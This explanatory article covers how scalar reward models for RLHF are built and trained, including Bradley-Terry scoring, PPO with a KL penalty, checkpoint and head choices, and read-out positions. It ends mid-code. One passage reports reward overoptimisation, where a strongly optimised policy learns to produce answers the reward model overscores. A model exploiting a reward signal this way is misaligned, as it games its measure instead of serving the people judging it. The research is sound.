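# Scalar reward models: scoring responses with a linear head on a pretrained transformer

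## What the reward model does and what it is made from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Training produces far more answers than people can judge, so developers fit the reward model to the judgments they have and then use it to score the answers. A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer.

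RLHF is now one of the methods developers use to train a language model further after its initial training on raw text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) groups it with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as maths problems. A learned reward is most useful where no such check exists, such as for judging whether an explanation is clear or a summary leaves out something important.

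### Why people compare, and why training needs a number

Most projects show an annotator two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than asking for a mark on a scale such as 1 to 5. People use scales differently, so one annotator's 4 is another's 3, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges the answers at the same time.

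In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against comparing on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, asking some for numbers and the others which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. For distances between cities, 46% of the comparisons derived from numbers were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks, but the error rates were closest, at 31% against 29%, for rating advertising taglines, the task most like judging prose. A tagline has no correct score, so "error" on that task could only mean disagreement between people.

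Later studies in other fields also favor comparisons over ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Agreement between the experts, measured from 0 to 1 by Kendall's W, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that eight people who compared image captions instead of rating them worked faster and more consistently. Neither study covers language model responses, so the case for comparisons there rests partly on analogy and partly on the method's past success.

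Comparisons also have drawbacks. Each one carries a single bit of information, and many together give a ranking without an absolute scale, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The winner may still be a bad answer. Lambert notes that "chosen" in preference datasets means better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. The model being trained, called the policy, tries something and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply that reward directly, because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. More annotators would not solve the second problem, which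 is that a comparison ranks two answers, whereas training needs a score for the single answer the policy writes. A function that gives every answer its own score, and whose scores agree with the comparisons, solves both problems.

Suppose an annotator sees the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" with two answers. Answer A is "About six minutes, then put it in cold water." Answer B is "Boiling is a popular way to cook eggs." The annotator picks A. The dataset gains one record containing the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, but not the annotator's reasons. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the chosen answer is, for example on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training the reward model.

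### The transformer underneath

The network that turns such records into scores is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains a self-attention step, which mixes information from other positions into the vector at each position, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately. The last block outputs one vector per position, called the hidden state. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), these vectors contain 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

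Attention in a decoder-only model is causal, meaning that each position can attend only to its own token and the tokens before it. A mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, which makes that position's weight zero. In the egg example, the hidden state at "minutes" in answer A can depend on the prompt and on "About six", but not on the advice about cold water that comes later. Only the last position can use the whole text.

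An ordinary language model ends with an output layer that turns each hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The KL penalty, described below, uses this product.

A reward model needs no prediction of the next token. It keeps the stack of blocks and has, in place of the output layer, a scalar head: a linear layer that multiplies one hidden state by one column of weights and so produces a single number. Xiao and Zhu write this as

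r(x, y) = h_last · W_r

where x is the prompt, y the response, h_last the hidden state at the last position and W_r the column of weights. For the egg prompt, the network processes the prompt with answer A and returns one number, then does the same for the prompt with answer B. Neither run has any information about the other answer.

### From two scores to a probability

What remains is a rule that connects two separate scores with one click. It cannot simply be that the higher score always wins, since people disagree about which answer is better. The annotators whom OpenAI trained for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The rule therefore has to give a probability. Nearly all the work on scalar reward models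 uses the one that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, so the predicted probability that a person would choose A over B is 82%. If the two scores were equal, it would be 50%.

The formula looks less arbitrary in its older form, which Lambert gives in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter in the web version of his book. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the score, A has a strength of 7.39 and B has a strength of 1.65, so A's chance of winning is 7.39 divided by 9.04, which is again 0.82. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, which are about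 4.5 to 1 here. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. Only the difference in scores affects the result, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%.

Bradley-Terry is a fairly strong assumption about people's preferences. Because each response has a single score, the formula cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert lists such circular preferences among the ways real judgments depart from the theory, but he considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' choices more probable under the formula.

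### The pipeline from demonstrations to reinforcement learning

The classic recipe puts these pieces in a fixed order, illustrated here with the amounts of data used for InstructGPT. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learns to predict those answers token by token. The resulting model can respond to a question instead of just continuing the text. Next, annotators compare answers that such models have produced, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors for this stage. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy and is trained on about 31,000 further prompts, which have no human labels.

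Another language model can also be the annotator in the second step. According to Lambert, academic studies find that preference data from models performs about as well as human data, while the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

During the last stage, the policy might answer the egg prompt with a new text, C: "Six minutes in boiling water, or seven if the egg is large." No annotator has compared C with anything, but the reward model still scores it, at 1.7, say. The single click affects this score because it helped shape a function that also applies to answers nobody has judged. The model gives the score once, when the answer is complete.

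The policy does not receive the full 1.7, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the complete reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β (beta) sets its strength. If the policy is about 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write answer C, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.4. If the policy is less likely than the reference policy to write an answer, the term becomes a bonus for that answer. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative.

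Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained. The second reason matters more to anyone who relies on the scores. When the researchers varied the strength of the penalty, moderate optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human judgment. A reward model is trained on limited data, so it scores some answers too highly, and a policy optimised strongly enough will learn to produce them.

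The classic recipes update the policy's parameters with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO relies on another network, the value function, which predicts from an unfinished answer what reward the finished one will earn. PPO makes the tokens responsible more likely when the actual reward is higher than predicted, and less likely when it is lower. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved beyond a narrow band around its earlier value, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Clipping restrains each step, but many small steps could still take the policy far from its starting point, so the KL penalty restrains the total distance.

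A PPO run therefore involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Xiao and Zhu describe all four as transformers of the same basic design. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train even a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which is small by present standards. Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model on them, so that the scores stay reliable as the policy's answers change.

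### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. If the three egg answers were the sample, the user would see A, which has the highest score at 2.0. The language model does not change, but every reply requires n generations and n scorings.

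The method also provides a test of the reward model that takes little compute, since a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the scores measure. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text. Summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller n, and at a clearly lower quality, than those selected by the reward models.

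Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it would select the same answer if all the scores were doubled or increased by ten. PPO also depends on their scale, because it weighs the score against the KL penalty. If the scores double while β stays the same, the penalty counts for half as much relative to the score.

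## Turning a pretrained transformer into a scorer

The developer loads a trained language model without its output layer, also called the unembedding layer or language-modelling head. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has d = 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that layer has roughly 525 million weights. The scalar head that replaces it has 4,096. Some models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to predict tokens at the output, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls weight tying. Removing the output layer of such a model saves no memory, because the model still uses the table at the input.

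Next, the developer puts the prompt and response into the model's chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An instruction-tuned model learned from text in its own template, so the scorer should receive the same markers in training and in use. Long texts also need a length limit. Setting it too low is especially harmful because truncation usually removes the end of the response, where the head computes the score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a series of open reward models, set the limit at about 16,000 tokens so that most of its data would fit.

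The rest takes a few lines:

```
backbone = load_pretrained(checkpoint)    # all blocks, no output layer
head     = linear(d, 1)                   # new weights

function score(prompt, response):
    text   = chat_template(prompt, response)
    tokens = tokenize(text)
    H      = backbone(tokens)             # one hidden state per token
    return head(H[last])                  # one number
```

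Here `last` is normally the position of the end-of-sequence token. The response is already complete, so the network processes all its tokens in one forward pass, whereas the policy needed a separate pass for each token it generated. According to Lambert, most implementations use something like the text-classification class in Hugging Face's Transformers library. His example code gives the head a bias, a constant added to every score. The bias cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so training on comparisons never changes it.

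A head can also have several outputs. The reward models in *HelpSteer2* (2024) produce five numbers from the last token of the response, one for each attribute that annotators rated. A developer who wants a single reward has to combine them.

### Initialising the head

The head has no pretrained weights, so the developer must choose its starting values. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes the predecessor of the series by Liu and colleagues, uses random values. Their size determines how far apart the first scores lie. The transformer's last normalisation step keeps the d entries of a hidden state at a typical size of around 1, and the score is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1/√d, each product has a variance of about 1/d. The d variances add up to about 1, so the first scores have a spread near 1 however wide the model is.

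Stiennon and colleagues gave the distribution of the initial head weights in their summarisation reward model as N(0, 1/(d + 1)). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of that work, identifies this as a typo because the original code uses 1/√(d + 1) as the standard deviation. If d is 4,096, reading the printed figure as a standard deviation would make the initial weights about 64 times too small.

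The head's weights can also start at zero. Every response then scores 0, every predicted probability is 50%, and the loss starts at log 2 (about 0.693). The gradient reaching the transformer is multiplied by the head's weights, so the first update changes only the head, and the transformer starts learning on the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends zeros or small random weights for the head of a value function, because wildly wrong early predictions make PPO unstable. That danger is smaller for a reward model, which finishes training before anyone uses its scores. Very large starting weights could still do harm by sending large gradients into the pretrained blocks.

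### The starting checkpoint

A developer can start from a base model, which has only learned to predict raw text, or from a version with further training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, about 3,000 pairs of responses in which the better one should score higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) made a similar comparison on a harder test that mostly requires picking the one right response from four. Both comparisons included Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 and released at several stages of training.

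| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues | RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The base model came last in both studies. Malik and colleagues also got a lower score with the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B (68.2) than with the instruction-tuned version (73.3). Skills from the additional training seem to carry over to the reward model. For example, Qwen's instruction-tuned models are strong at mathematics, and a reward model built on the 7B version scored 71.6 on the mathematics questions, compared with 69.9 for one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

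Studies disagree about whether the training steps after supervised fine-tuning make a model a better starting point for a reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues report that these steps lower the reward model's score by 3–5%. Malik and colleagues found an average gain of half a point when they started from Tulu 3 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model. Mathematics rose from 57.9 to 62.8, while safety fell from 89.8 to 86.0. Malik and colleagues also trained on about 350,000 pairs, far more than Ahrabian and colleagues used, so the effect may depend on the data as well as on the test. On this evidence, a base model is a poor choice, but choosing among the later checkpoints requires testing them.

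The model family matters too. More than half of the 30 highest entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues tested 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters and found that the best model of similar size improved on Llama by 3% to 14%, with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as the most reliable alternatives. Llama can do better with other training data. Liu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on the same 26 million pairs, and their Llama 3.1 8B model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, against 78.2 for Qwen3 8B. Published benchmark results for the candidate models only help to narrow the search, because many correlate strongly with reward model quality but, as Ahrabian and colleagues found, often fail to identify the few best candidates.

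In reinforcement learning, another consideration is whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B with PPO and averaged the results over nine tasks. Nine reasonably accurate reward models from the Tulu line, trained on prompts like those used in PPO, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. These three gave the best results in best-of-n sampling, so they were not bad at scoring responses in general. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished scorer.

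That advice may be too strict. Liu and colleagues used their Llama-based 8B reward model to train a policy from another family, Qwen2.5 7B, and the policy's average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 52.3. Chat benchmarks measure qualities such as helpfulness and style, whereas the Tulu tasks mostly test knowledge and skills, so both results could be right. Choosing a reward model from the policy's family does have a practical advantage, because the two models usually share a tokenizer. If they do not, the training code has to convert each response back into text and tokenize it again before scoring it.

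### Which weights to train

Developers usually train all the weights, in both the new head and the pretrained blocks. The hidden states can then learn to represent differences between good and bad responses that next-token prediction didn't require. This takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. Liu and colleagues used 64 Nvidia H800 processors to train models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also found that using batches of 10,240 pairs instead of 256 achieved the same quality with about 35% less computation.

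Full training needs a low learning rate. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B on one dataset at several rates. After two passes through the data at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the model scored 63.5 on RewardBench 2. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it scored 52.9 after two passes and 49.8 after three. Eight of their eighteen best models were trained for two passes, although common practice is to stop after one to avoid overfitting.

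At the other extreme, a developer can freeze the transformer and train only the head. With a linear head, the difference between two scores is then

r(A) − r(B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

where h_A and h_B are the fixed hidden states of the two responses and w is the head's column of weights. Training becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two vectors, a problem with no false minima in which to get stuck. The developer can also compute the hidden states once and store them. The drawback is that the head can only weigh features that the frozen model already represents, and only in a straight sum.

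*OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation that needed a reward model that took little compute, loosens the second restriction by using a small neural network as the head. The head reduces the 2,048 numbers in each hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B to 512, applies a nonlinear function and then computes the score. It has about a million weights, while the transformer stays frozen and compressed to 4 bits per weight. Training used 8,000 pairs and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, dozens of times higher than the rates for full training. A high rate is less risky here because it cannot damage the pretrained weights.

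Adapters are a compromise between training the whole transformer and training only the head. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, adapters of rank 16 have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. The head is new, so the developer trains it in full and has to save it with the adapters. If the reference policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint, one copy of the transformer in memory can serve as both, with the adapters switched off for the policy and on for the reward model. Full training remains the safer default where hardware allows it, since it places no limit on how the hidden states can change, but a small project may get enough accuracy from adapters or even from a head alone.

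Developers normally switch off dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. *Tulu 3* (2024) disables it for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows. With dropout on, the two responses in a pair would pass through slightly different random versions of the network, adding noise to the difference between their scores. The problem is worse in PPO, which computes each token's probability once when the policy generates it and again during the update. If dropout makes those values differ widely, PPO may clip every ratio between them, and the policy learns nothing from the batch. *OR Else* uses 10% dropout, but only inside its small head, where it can guard against overfitting on 8,000 pairs.

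### How large the scorer should be

Larger reward models are generally more accurate when trained on the same data. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues measured scores of 72.8 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 76.1 for the 70B version. In *HelpSteer2*, switching from Llama 3 70B to Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B raised the RewardBench score from 88.8 to 92.0, but this changed the model family as well as the size.

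A small reward model trained on better data can outscore a much larger one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model by Liu and colleagues averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model in their comparison, averaged 73.8. They trained no models larger than 8 billion parameters, citing the cost of training and the practicalities of deployment.

The reward model does not need to match the policy in size. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, whose largest policy had 175 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy with several scorers. Its average on the four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 38.2 with their 4B scorer and to 40.9 with their 8B scorer, but only to 34.4 with an older 27B scorer from the same company. Greater reward model accuracy can also stop improving the policy. In PPO experiments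 by Malik and colleagues, matched reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced almost equally good policies.

Memory is often the deciding factor, since PPO keeps four networks running. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) starts the value function as a copy of the reward model, whose head can produce a number at any token, so doubling the size of the reward model also doubles the size of the value function.

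### The design in current use

The basic design has hardly changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still presents a pretrained language model with a linear projection as the typical reward model, in sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as a decoder-only transformer with a pairwise loss at the last token, and proposes a change to it.

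Skywork-Reward-V2 is the most prominent recent open example. Its eight models, built on Llama 3 and Qwen3, use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and Liu and colleagues attribute their results to the quality and amount of data. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of the same design and released several, including ones based on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct.

Programs have replaced reward models on tasks with checkable results. They compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run generated code against tests. *Tulu 3* trained its policy with PPO on rewards from such checks, and also considered adding these rewards to a reward model's score.

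The other alternative is a generative judge, a language model that is given instructions for judging and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a panel of strong language models did better than the group's best scalar model on two benchmarks of objective correctness (89.6 against 87.2 and 87.8 against 83.4), but worse on the other five, which lean more towards subjective preference. The panel dates from 2025, and a newer one might well do better. The 2025 panel also had to generate many answers for each verdict, while the scalar model needed one forward pass per response.

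Another weakness of using a judge's marks as rewards is that they often tie, whereas a scalar head almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate four candidate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several of them the same mark. A policy learns nothing from a choice between responses with equal rewards.

Many projects use a judge to label the comparisons and a scalar model to score the policy's responses. GPT-4o made the roughly 270,000 comparisons in the Tulu 3 preference data, and Liu and colleagues had language models label much of their data, using human-checked examples as a guide.

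## Choosing the position from which the score is read

The scalar head can turn any token's hidden state into a number, so the developer has to choose which one to score. Developers usually choose the last token's, the only one that can depend on the whole text under causal attention. In the egg example, a score read at "minutes" would be the same whether the answer went on to recommend cold water or a microwave.

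Classifiers built on BERT, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other, usually read the hidden state of a special classification token at the first position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the scalar reward model as the same structure, except that it reads the last token's hidden state. In a causal model, a classification token at the front can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tried this placement with Llama 3.2 3B, adding a trainable token before each text and classifying the text from that token's hidden state. Results were barely above chance on one dataset and collapsed on the other.

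### Ending the text with a marker

The last token could be an ordinary word or full stop, or a special marker that closes every text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared the two options by training preference models with and without an "end-of-context" token after each text. The models with this token computed the score from its hidden state.

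The models with the marker performed better, whether training began directly from a language model or after an extra round of training on comparisons from public websites. Askell and colleagues report similar results on all their datasets, but they show the gain only in a graph, without stating its size. They used the token that normally starts a sequence as the marker, and they note that many others would work. The choice of token therefore seems to matter less than using the same one throughout, as they did in both rounds of training.

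Askell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gain but did not test them separately. One is that a few late words can reverse the meaning of a text, so a marker helps by showing that the text is complete. For example, adding "per egg" to "Boil the eggs for six minutes" turns good advice into bad advice. The other is that, without a marker, any token at which the text could plausibly stop might be the scoring position. The network then has to produce a sensible score at many positions instead of one.

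A marker may also make the two responses in a pair easier to compare. Without one, the score is read at each response's last token, which may be a full stop in one response and a word in the other. With a marker, the input token at the scoring position is always the same, so any difference between the hidden states comes from the text before it.

Scoring at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token has since become the usual practice. Lambert describes this token's hidden state as a common source of the score, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* assumes that every response ends with the token. In the standard recipe, the network also produces outputs at all other positions, but developers discard them in both training and use.

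### Combining several positions

Instead of choosing one position, a developer can pool the hidden states of many. Let h_1 to h_T be the hidden states of a response with T tokens. The common forms of pooling are:

mean: h_mean = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

max: entry j of h_max = the largest value of entry j among h_1, …, h_T

attention: h_att = a_1 h_1 + … + a_T h_T, with a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (e^(q·h_1) + … + e^(q·h_T))

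In attention pooling, q is a trainable vector. The coefficients a_t are positive and add up to 1, so training can give more weight to the most informative positions. All three methods produce one vector of the same length as a single hidden state, so the scalar head works without changes.

Mean pooling has a simple interpretation when the head is linear. If w is the head's column of weights and b its bias, then

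w · h_mean + b = [(w · h_1 + b) + … + (w · h_T + b)] / T

Because the head is linear, mean pooling gives the same score as applying the head at each of the T tokens and averaging the results, and attention pooling gives a weighted average of the same per-token scores. This equivalence doesn't hold for max pooling, which may take each entry of the pooled vector from a different token, or for a head with a nonlinear layer.

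Averaging over all tokens is a problem when a response goes wrong near the end. Suppose a 200-token response contains a fatal error at token 190, such as a wrong final dose after a correct calculation. Because attention is causal, the error cannot affect the hidden states at tokens 1 to 189. Only the 11 states at tokens 190 to 200 can reflect it, and they make up 5.5% of the average.

Suppose the per-token score is 1.0 for the 189 tokens before the error and −3.0 for the 11 tokens from the error onward, while a correct response scores 1.0 throughout. Mean pooling gives the faulty response (189 × 1.0 − 11 × 3.0) / 200 = 0.78. The correct response leads by only 0.22, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer it 55% of the time. Reading the last token gives a lead of 4.0 and a prediction of 98%. For mean pooling to match that lead, the per-token score would have to fall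 by about 73 at the error instead of 4. Training can enlarge this drop somewhat, but the transformer's final normalisation step limits how far the hidden states themselves can move.

Mean pooling can give early errors more weight than late ones. In a 200-token response, 191 states could reflect a mistake at token 10, but only 11 could reflect one at token 190, so the earlier mistake would get about 17 times the weight. People judging the whole answer have no reason to weigh errors this way.

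Some methods reduce the imbalance by giving more weight to later positions. SGPT, a text embedding method, averages the hidden states with weights that increase with position. If the weights are proportional to position, the last 11 tokens in the example receive about 11% of the total weight. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good research questions, pools only the last 50 output tokens in its reward model. An error at token 190 of 200 would then affect 11 of the 50 pooled states, or 22%.

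Attention pooling could solve the problem by giving nearly all the weight to the end, but it would then be almost the same as reading the last token. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, found a similar problem with max pooling when they trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer. Their network estimated the probability of an error after every step, and the largest estimate was used to score the whole solution. The network soon made meaningful predictions only after the final step and gave a trivial value after all the others. Jia and colleagues argue that attention pooling is prone to the same failure, since the final position alone has enough information to predict the label. This defeats the purpose of a process reward model, but for a reward model that only scores complete responses,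 it suggests that flexible pooling may add little.

Whatever the pooling method, the pool should normally include only the response's hidden states. In a causal model, the prompt's hidden states are identical for both responses in a pair, so they add no information about which is better. But if the responses differ in length, the prompt makes up a different share of each average, and this alone can change which response scores higher.

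### What comparisons of read-outs have found

Few controlled comparisons of read-out positions use reward models. The closest is *You Only Judge Once*, in which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a scorer for text, images and video on Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model. The scorer takes all the candidate responses in one sequence and computes a score for each. They trained versions with different read-outs on the same 73,000 examples and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. The last token of each response gave 64.8% and the mean over its tokens gave 64.6%. Several combinations of the first and last tokens gave 62.7% to 63.4%.

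A difference of 0.2 points is too small to favor the last token over the mean. The result may also not carry over fully to an ordinary reward model, because later responses can attend to earlier ones in this scorer, and its head has a nonlinear layer. Yang and colleagues also read each score just before the separator between responses, so their experiment compares positions within the response and does not test an end marker like Anthropic's.

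The last token had a clearer advantage in an earlier study. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) built a small scorer from a language model's hidden states. The scorer applied a linear classifier to the last token's hidden state at each layer and combined the results. When it averaged over all the tokens instead, best-of-n sampling mostly produced less safe responses, and some were less safe than those of the base model without selection. The study tested only safety, and its scorer was much simpler than a fully trained reward model.

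Text classification also requires one judgment about a whole text, so it provides more evidence. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* compared read-outs on two datasets with four random seeds each. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, studied models that answer fixed questions about a text by choosing among listed options. That study trained a small head and low-rank adapters on Qwen3-0.6B, and represented each question and option by either its last token or the mean over its tokens.

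| Comparison | Measure | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy, six reward benchmarks | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Rastogi | Accuracy, 15 sources used in training | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Rastogi | Accuracy, five other sources | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* | F1 × 100, one label per text | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* | F1 × 100, several labels per text | 86.6 | 85.1 |

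F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The last token and the mean are never more than 1.5 points apart in the table, and the mean is ahead once. After training, a causal model can evidently do well with either. These averages don't show what happens when the decisive error comes late, the case in which the last token should have its largest advantage according to the arithmetic. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026), on models that retrieve items for recommendation, also found the EOS token more effective than the mean.

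Other results favor pooling. *PoolBench* (2026) tested how well different summaries of the hidden states in three language models reveal concepts such as toxicity, frustration and sentiment. It measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On six concepts of moderate difficulty, hierarchical pooling scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token. However, averaging is better suited to finding a concept that a text expresses in many places than to judging whether a response is correct.

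*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on how much the pooled vector can change when the input changes slightly. For n tokens, the bound for mean pooling is 1/√n times the bound for the last token, so at 200 tokens it is about 14 times lower. Mean pooling is therefore steadier, but it can also hide a small change that matters. The bounds describe worst cases and don't predict accuracy. In the paper's experiments, no method was best on every task, and on one banking dataset the last token did far worse than the mean.

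The last token is the sensible default when the whole causal reward model is trained. It needs no extra weights, performs about as well as mean pooling in the closest comparison, and does not dilute the effect of errors late in the response. Developers who freeze the transformer have more reason to test pooling, because training cannot change how it gathers information at the last token.

### When pooling makes sense

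Pooling is more natural in a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, where all 200 hidden states of a 200-token response can reflect an error at token 190, rather than only the last 11. The head can read the first hidden state, the last or the mean, and the best choice depends on how the encoder learned to represent texts.

Removing the causal mask from a decoder-only model does not automatically give it the same ability. Rastogi trained otherwise identical models with causal and bidirectional attention and tested them on the five sources left out of training. With last-token read-outs, the causal model reached 78.0% accuracy and the bidirectional model 66.2%. Mean pooling raised the bidirectional model to 70.7%, still below the causal model's 76.8% with the same pooling. Rastogi notes that developers of text-embedding models have removed the mask and trained their models to work without it.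 Larger adapters or longer training might have closed the gap, but Rastogi tested neither.

Long texts are the other plausible case. The last hidden state has to summarise the whole text in a few thousand numbers, and Ennadir and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of read-out is biased towards recent tokens. Pooling could help when the quality being scored is spread through the text, such as the tone of a long story. It could make scores worse when the quality depends on one sentence, such as the conclusion of a proof. None of the comparisons above measures how a reward model's read-outs change with length, so a developer who scores long documents should test both methods on their own data and separate the results by length.

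### Reading a padding position

Reading the score from the wrong position rarely causes an error message, because the head returns a number wherever the code applies it. Padding is a common cause of this mistake. To process several texts at once, the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. An attention mask marks real text with ones and padding with zeros.

If the padding is on the right and the code always reads the score at the final position, only the longest text in the batch is scored at its own last token. For all the others, the head reads a padding token. That token may still attend to the response, so its score can look reasonable, and the training loss may even fall. However, a response's score will then depend on what else is in the batch. To check for this, the developer can score a short response alone and then in a batch with a much longer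 one. The two scores should agree except for small rounding differences.

A safe rule is to find the rightmost position that the mask marks as real text:

```
positions = arange(T)                            # 0, 1, ..., T-1
last      = (positions * attention_mask).argmax(dim=1)
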